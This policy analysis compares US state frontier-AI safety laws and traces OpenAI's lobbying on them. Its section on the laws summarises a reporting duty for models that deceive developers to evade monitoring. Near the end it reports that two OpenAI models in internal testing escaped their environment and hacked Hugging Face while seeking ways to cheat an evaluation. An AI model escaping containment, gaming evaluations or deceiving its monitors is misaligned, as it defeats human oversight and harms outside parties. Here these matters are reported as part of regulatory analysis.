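Meta comes much closer to the full strategy, but only if "lighter" means lighter for Meta. For parents, an app store law may well be stricter than having no age checks. Meta's rivals also had the money and motive to warn legislators about the bills' effects. When companies agree on a bill, as they mostly did on state privacy laws, legislators are less likely to hear such warnings from anyone with comparable resources.

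## What the California, New York and Illinois AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models and the disasters they could cause. The three laws share most of their wording. They mainly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None forbids releasing a dangerous model, though a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 and the first version of New York's law would have.

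### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these models at a cost of more than $10 million. Its main safety duty, set out in AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

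Developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms. A court judging whether they had done so could consider how good the developer's safety plan was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of other companies with similarly powerful models. The standard would probably have risen as industry practices improved.

Before training a model, a developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the model, and the ability to shut it down promptly. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model for anyone to download would not have had to shut down other people's copies.

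From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a court order to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

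Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). After the veto, a state working group wrote a report on regulating these models, and legislators drew on it for their next attempt.

### What California enacted instead

The same state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced the next attempt, SB 53. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

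AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, so the law still regulates models by size, which was part of Newsom's objection to the earlier bill. The main change was to the duties, most of which now fall only on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above that threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

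The revenue test can exempt a well-funded start-up from some of SB 53's requirements. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a company that had spent $200 million training a model but had not sold anything. Under SB 53, that company must still publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a safety plan. It also doesn't face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

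A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

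The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

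Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives expert help with biological weapons and that users can easily get around the safeguards. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 allows the release if the developer's own framework does. If the framework doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty, but the developer could apparently loosen the framework first and publish the new version up to 30 days later. The developer would still have to summarise its assessment of the danger at release and could not mislead the public about the danger, so the likely reaction might be the main deterrent.

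The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test or safeguard into a statute, but it is less persuasive against SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which left the choice of safeguards largely to the developer.

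SB 53 also changed which incidents a company has to report. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a covered model within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days and requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore know that a criminal group had its most capable model and have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was hurt.

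If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or other controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If any reportable incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours.

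The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue and much smaller than the penalties in SB 1047. But SB 53's penalties are easier to trigger, because the attorney general can seek them over a missing document or a broken promise in a developer's framework, even if nobody was harmed or in danger.

The whistleblower protections narrowed in a similar way. SB 1047 covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can sue and recover legal fees. If they show that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished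 them even if they had not spoken up.

Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the bill's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but under the final version, passed in 2025, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

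SB 53 is clearly less demanding than SB 1047, but SB 1047 is an imperfect comparison for the second test of the defensive strategy, which depends on what the state could realistically have adopted. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. He was still governor in 2025 and would probably have vetoed the same bill again.

### New York's two versions

New York is a better case for that test, because its legislature passed a stricter bill that needed only the governor's signature. Both houses approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It had no shutdown requirement, and legislators had dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. But New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included a ban like SB 1047's on deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical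 harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls this ban "strict liability", but that term normally means a company is liable however careful it was. Under the RAISE Act, the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Harm done by another person using the model would have counted only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it.

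The RAISE Act bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train, but its penalties would have risen with training cost. The RAISE Act bill also covered certain smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

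The amendments replaced the original article with a version of California's law. The text in New York State Senate (2026) also copies SB 53's opening findings. Like California's, New York's legislature declares that its state leads the world in AI, praises the state's "remarkable public and private universities" and expresses hope for advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

Hochul had a point about specificity, since a developer can't be sure in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk. But the new text is specific only about the documents a developer has to produce. It dropped the ban and the duties to put appropriate safeguards in place and to keep detailed records of safety tests. The maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk,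 but under the new text, as in California, they have to report it only if someone was hurt.

New York's law has some provisions of its own. It kept the state's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. It also created an office to run the law within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for this oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it at least every two years.

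The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature, a power no agency has under SB 53. If it uses that power, New York's law could become considerably stricter than California's. The amended law still has much weaker safety duties and penalties than the bill that reached Hochul's desk, so it meets the test of being lighter than the realistic alternative. This comparison doesn't show what part the companies played in weakening the bill.

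### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Legislators based it largely on the California and New York laws, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents but may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material failures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must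 publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Much of this comes from SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed. Both texts call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and both require the lead auditor to sign the report. Illinois enacted the provision two years after the veto and may have taken the wording from SB 1047 itself or from another bill that had borrowed it.

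The Illinois audit is still weaker than the one in SB 1047, because the auditor has less to check. Both audits cover compliance with the developer's duties, but under SB 1047 these included taking reasonable care and not releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. An Illinois auditor can discover that a company skipped a safety test that its framework promised, which an outsider might never learn from a published summary. But a company that promised only a superficial test would comply by carrying it out. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general read the full audit report, while Illinois lets the developer redact the copy it shows to officials.

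Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that Illinois has no system for licensing the auditors. The law requires them to have relevant expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but doesn't name a body to set standards for AI safety.

Illinois also included the whistleblower protections that New York had left out. They closely follow California's, including an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person reporting. But the whistleblower section omits California's provisions on legal fees and the burden of proof. The act also creates no private right of action, so an employee who wants to sue has to rely on the state's existing Whistleblower Act.

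The table compares the five texts, using the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed in 2025. All five use the threshold of 10^26 operations and rely on the attorney general to seek the main penalties.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further test for the main duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
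| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Main documents | Safety protocol, yearly compliance statement | Framework, report on each new model | Safety protocol | Framework, report on each new model | Framework from 2028, report on each new model |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
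| Theft of a model reportable before anyone is hurt | Yes, if it raises the risk | No | Yes, if it raises the risk | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10%, then 30% of computing cost | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

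### Whether the laws are getting weaker or stronger

The laws became weaker when California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, and again when New York replaced its own bill with most of SB 53. Both replacements dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and no state has restored it.

Since SB 53, each new law has mostly added to the one before. New York shortened the reporting deadline, tripled the penalty for repeat violations and gave an agency the power to make rules. Illinois kept New York's deadline and higher penalty, brought back whistleblower protections and added an audit requirement. It did not copy New York's general rulemaking power. It also delayed the framework requirement until 2028, but this should make little difference to companies that already publish one under California's law.

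Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. They share whole definitions and the same ten subjects for a safety framework. Many of the state privacy bills copied each other less closely, and some shared only a general structure. Three laws are too few to establish a trend, but so far later states have used the template as a minimum to build on, even though it began as a retreat.

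The strictest of the three laws matters most to a developer that offers the same model nationwide, because the developer can't easily audit only the Illinois part of its safety work. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators estimate the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, so few large developers could realistically avoid them. A company that supported SB 53 expecting other states to copy it unchanged will therefore have to pay for an audit that SB 53 doesn't require.

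All three states also planned for a federal law by letting developers meet their incident-reporting duties through federal rules that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois lets developers comply with the whole act this way, but only if the federal rules also require comparable outside audits. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate work without overriding the states, as long as its rules were strong enough. By contrast, California bars local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

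### California's laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that independently assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out certain audits related to compliance with state law.

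Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a company whose AI model was certified by an approved private body would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but injured people would have depended on a private body's judgement. By January 2026 the bill had changed a great deal and proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI.

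Legislators removed the commission that August, along with provisions for the state to develop minimum safety standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed those changes and noted that the amended bill did not require any developer to be audited. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the final law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect in January 2027, and working groups will help the state identify suitable safety standards.

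The Business Software Alliance still opposed both AB 1405 and SB 813, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were finished. OpenAI supported both bills. The trade group's objection is stronger against AB 1405, which will require auditors to register, than against SB 813, which adds little to anyone's costs while it remains voluntary.

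The two laws could give California a supply of qualified auditors before it requires anyone to use them. If the state later copied Illinois's audit requirement, much of the preparation would already be done. But Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, a year before California must open its register, so developers and auditors may have settled on working methods by the time it opens.

Newsom signed more AI laws on September 30. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) highlights protections for workers, patients and people whose likeness others have faked. Another of the laws requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. It addresses one of the dangers behind SB 53, biological weapons, but regulates the companies that supply genetic material.

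### When evidence of compliance is due

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on safety incidents starting in January 2027. New York's equivalent reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law had taken effect by early December 2026, so developers could not have broken them by then.

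California's first report will give the public limited information because it must combine and anonymise the incidents, and the state's public records law does not give people access to the original reports. A low number of incidents could mean that models are behaving safely, or that few incidents meet the definition, which usually requires someone to have been hurt. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published the required documents and whether it has weakened its framework since the previous version.

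Publishing those documents may have required little new work. When legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets companies put the required information in the reports they normally release with a new model. The main change for these companies is that they now risk a penalty if they stop publishing a framework or ignore the one they have published.

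## OpenAI's plan to build a national standard from state laws

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in early 2025 it asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws. By mid-2026 it was encouraging other states to copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and asking Congress to turn them into a national rule that states could not exceed. The company calls this reverse federalism. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, has said he modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for state privacy laws. But OpenAI has also supported some requirements that a company following that model would probably resist.

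### Asking Washington for relief

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

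The following March, the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis, for example by helping it learn about the risks of new models. In exchange, participating companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced that year, as well as liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

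Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. If Congress had agreed, it would have displaced state duties without replacing them with federal ones, much as the House moratorium would have. His main argument was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is probably true, but the same argument applies to almost any American safety rule, including the federal ones OpenAI now supports.

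OpenAI's position on the moratorium was vague. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, thinks this strongly suggested that OpenAI favoured a moratorium, although Lehane did not endorse one.

### California and New York in 2025

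The Senate removed the moratorium that summer, and California's legislature was considering SB 53. On August 11, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

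OpenAI already met the second condition, or nearly did, because it had committed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. The week before, it had also announced that it would sign the European code, so the proposal would have required it to do almost nothing new. The European route was easier to defend because the code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, whereas an agreement with a federal agency might contain whatever the company and the agency had negotiated.

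Lehane also suggested that California could create "a national model for states to follow", an approach he later called reverse federalism. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to exempt small developers, arguing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Newsom signed SB 53 without the broad exemption OpenAI wanted, though the law lets developers use equivalent federal rules for incident reports. OpenAI may have had more success with the rest of the bill. Politico reports that the California and New York laws followed "substantial input" from OpenAI's lobbyists and largely reflect the company's preferences. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents of SB 53 made their case mostly privately in Wiener's office. The public record therefore doesn't show which changes any one company won.

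Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. He is not a neutral source, since Encode sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on it. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. But Lehane said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors, whom he called "incredibly important".

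New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). Legislators at first refused to weaken their bill that much, and they won some changes before she signed it. Calvin attributes Hochul's position largely to pressure from OpenAI. Lehane said Hochul and Newsom were particularly sensitive to the risk that a strict law would cost their states some of the economic benefits of AI. A governor worried about that might have chosen California's text even without pressure, just as Vermont's governor asked for Connecticut's privacy law in 2024.

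In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Lehane says that OpenAI still preferred a federal standard but that New York joining California was "a big step in the right direction".

### The Illinois bill with a liability shield

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for certain disasters if they published safety documents. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

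The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defined these disasters as incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

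SB 3444 would have given developers the most protection from liability for the worst disasters. If a developer carelessly missed a flaw in its safeguards and a terrorist used the model to build a biological weapon that killed 200 people, the victims' families would have had to show that the developer was reckless. If the weapon had killed 50 people, injured no one else and done little property damage, the shield would not have applied, and the families could have sued for ordinary negligence.

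In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law doesn't usually require proof that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities acted intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped draft stricter liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

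SB 3444 combined several of OpenAI's earlier requests. In March 2025 Lehane had asked for liability protections, and that August he had asked California to accept a federal agreement or the European code in place of its own requirements. The bill made a very similar allowance for a developer that already had a suitable protocol. It also accepted compliance with another state's similar law, and the act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

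OpenAI at first defended the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In written testimony that May, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told legislators, "we do not support the liability safe harbor". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

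This explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main purpose. Developers had to publish the safety protocol and report to get the shield, but the bill set no penalty for publishing neither. Without the shield, they would have had little reason to comply. The bill never left committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Supporting the Illinois audits

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill requiring yearly outside audits, the same week it disavowed the shield. This appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed outside audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. New York legislators had dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act because of industry opposition.

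Other business groups objected to the audits. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups, told legislators that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. He also complained that Illinois was breaking the principle of "three states all following the same framework" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that without national standards, auditors would have to make subjective judgements.

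Kudon's point about cost is weak for now, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though he argued that this would soon be a small sum for an AI company. A company whose main aim was to keep the template light or uniform should have raised his other objection too, but OpenAI told legislators that the bill would help create a national standard. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, Governing reports.

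OpenAI may have supported annual audits to avoid new liability. SB 315 began as SB 3261, which Munis reports would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Another Illinois bill would have defined AI as a product. SB 315 created no civil liability, and its sponsor added an amendment to make that clear. But nothing suggests that either of the other bills was close to passing, and OpenAI could have asked for a copy of New York's law with no audits.

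Calvin had expected this. He told Politico that there was "some kind of complexity here that is genuinely tricky". He thought OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", while its position in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. His concession is more significant because he had fought the company over earlier bills.

### What Lehane took from the privacy campaign

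Lehane described the strategy to Politico in an interview published on May 20, 2026, when SB 315 was still before the legislature. With Congress deadlocked, he wanted "a bunch of the big states to come together and mirror each other" and create a national standard in practice. He modeled the strategy on the industry's success with state privacy laws.

He also explained why OpenAI had not simply opposed regulation. He said that California, New York and Illinois were going to act anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. This reasoning underlies the defensive strategy, but few companies state it so openly.

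But Lehane also said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules because public confidence in AI depended on the government having a role, which has little to do with avoiding stricter laws. A company worried about public opposition has some reason to want rules that voters will take seriously. Industry-backed AI laws could fail to win that confidence, since privacy advocates widely dismissed the laws based on the privacy template as gifts to the industry.

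The two campaigns also treated additions to the template differently. The privacy lobbyists offered weaker versions to Republican states and discouraged Montana from copying Connecticut. OpenAI let Illinois add audits and then included them in the standard it recommended elsewhere. Lehane expected Republican states to emphasize children's safety more.

OpenAI has since hired more people to promote the plan. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that the company recruited Jessica Schumer, who led Amazon's policy work in New York, to cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican hired from Meta, took charge of the Southeast.

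### The June blueprint

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress would first adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, hire auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Some of the proposed duties go further than the state laws. For example, New York dropped a duty to put safeguards in place, and OpenAI's proposal would restore that duty and apply it nationwide. The table compares the proposal with the three state laws.

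| Subject | State laws | OpenAI's federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Developers describe them in a framework | Developers put them in place and justify any remaining risk |
| Theft of a model | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Unauthorised access to sensitive model weights is reportable |
| Yearly outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Required |
| Government testing before release | None | Required for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
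| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount given |

The second step would give CAISI permanent legal status, more money and staff, and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release.

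If CAISI found that a new model gives expert help with biological weapons and recommended stronger safeguards, the developer could still release the model unchanged, as long as it published the finding and explained its response. CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed the deadline because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty before anyone knew the result.

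The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The institute contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a release.

There is a case for denying CAISI that power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the way to avoid a licensing regime was to have a civilian agency do the testing, mostly outside classified systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought a sufficiently alarming result would make national security officials act even without specific authority, and that the major developers would cooperate. That may be right for an obvious emergency, but it is less reassuring when a developer and CAISI disagree about a serious but uncertain risk.

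OpenAI also proposed regular assessments by private organisations certified by CAISI. These would cover areas including security, powerful models used inside a company, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed way to measure such progress, and that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones.

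The third part of the blueprint covers national preparedness. It includes stronger controls on chip exports, spending on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a ban on federal agencies using frontier models that no recognised evaluator has tested.

### What would happen to state laws

OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework was in place. States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection, electricity and education.

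This would be a broad ceiling on state law because it covers risks rather than particular duties. If Congress required safety frameworks but dropped the audits during negotiations, Illinois could lose its own audit requirement, which deals with the same risks, with no federal audit to replace it. A narrower clause would override state rules on safety frameworks only if Congress had adopted its own, and would leave Illinois's audits in place. Thezvi favoured something like this. He worried that states might otherwise keep the power to pass harmful AI laws while losing the power to pass the ones that matter, and that Congress might never act again.

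He also thought the state laws were already weak compromises, so Congress should go beyond them if it was going to stop states from doing so. If a company offers the existing laws as a starting point, further bargaining may produce a weaker federal law. OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism by calling the state laws a "foundation" for federal legislation and "not its endpoint".

Congress can override state laws immediately, but CAISI would need years to hire staff, develop tests and certify assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap in which state laws no longer apply and the federal system doesn't yet work. OpenAI said preemption should come with the framework "in place", but the framework could become law long before CAISI could test every major model. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had shown it could meet its deadlines.

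OpenAI's position on liability had moved far from SB 3444. The blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, but it doesn't say whether victims could still sue under state negligence law after preemption.

In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed three essential elements for state laws: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond these and said that states should not have to manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. He was right that federal experts have access to classified information that states lack. But none of the three state laws requires state officials to test models, so he was arguing against laws that states might pass later.

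### After OpenAI's models broke out

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, though California's law did not require it to, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

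OpenAI's own blueprint had a similar gap. It asked developers to report serious incidents "involving deployed models", and these models were still in testing.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. But the request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, which left little time to act on it that year.

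OpenAI also defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get around another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that broke into a hospital's network and shut down equipment without exposing any data might not have counted. In September, the company described a disclosure duty that would also cover damage to another organisation's systems and require prompt written notice to those affected.

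Lehane's September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), went further than anything OpenAI had previously published on state laws. He called for mandatory national safety rules and said states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted. Two months after warning of policy creep, he wrote that making state laws consistent did not mean freezing their requirements. He also said OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

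Lehane listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. He left out the company's earlier efforts to weaken them, which Calvin and several news outlets have described. He was more candid about the four California bills OpenAI endorsed the same day, admitting that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

OpenAI endorsed the four bills after the legislature had passed them, and Newsom signed two, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day OpenAI announced its support. Most of the bills would place little burden on OpenAI. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires it to undergo an audit, and AB 1864 puts its main duties on gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment.

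SB 1119, on chatbots and young people, requires companies such as OpenAI to check users' ages, assess risks, undergo independent audits and provide parental controls. Newsom signed it the next day as Adam's Law, named after a teenager who took his own life after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. OpenAI had negotiated the text with the bill's authors, and Forlini reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part too. The law can make companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, whereas five months earlier OpenAI was backing a bill to limit developers' liability for much larger disasters.

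OpenAI's new support for regulation has limits. In December 2025 it had urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their work was in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The company evidently found safety rules easier to accept than disclosures that might help people sue it.

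### Why OpenAI changed its position

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for monitoring and compliance staff. He added that the rules might be necessary for safety.

There is little evidence so far that OpenAI is trying to burden small rivals. SB 53 exempts them from its main duties, and OpenAI argued for exempting small developers in 2025 and again in September 2026. A company trying to burden start-ups would have asked for a lower revenue threshold. OpenAI's largest competitors can afford the same safeguards.

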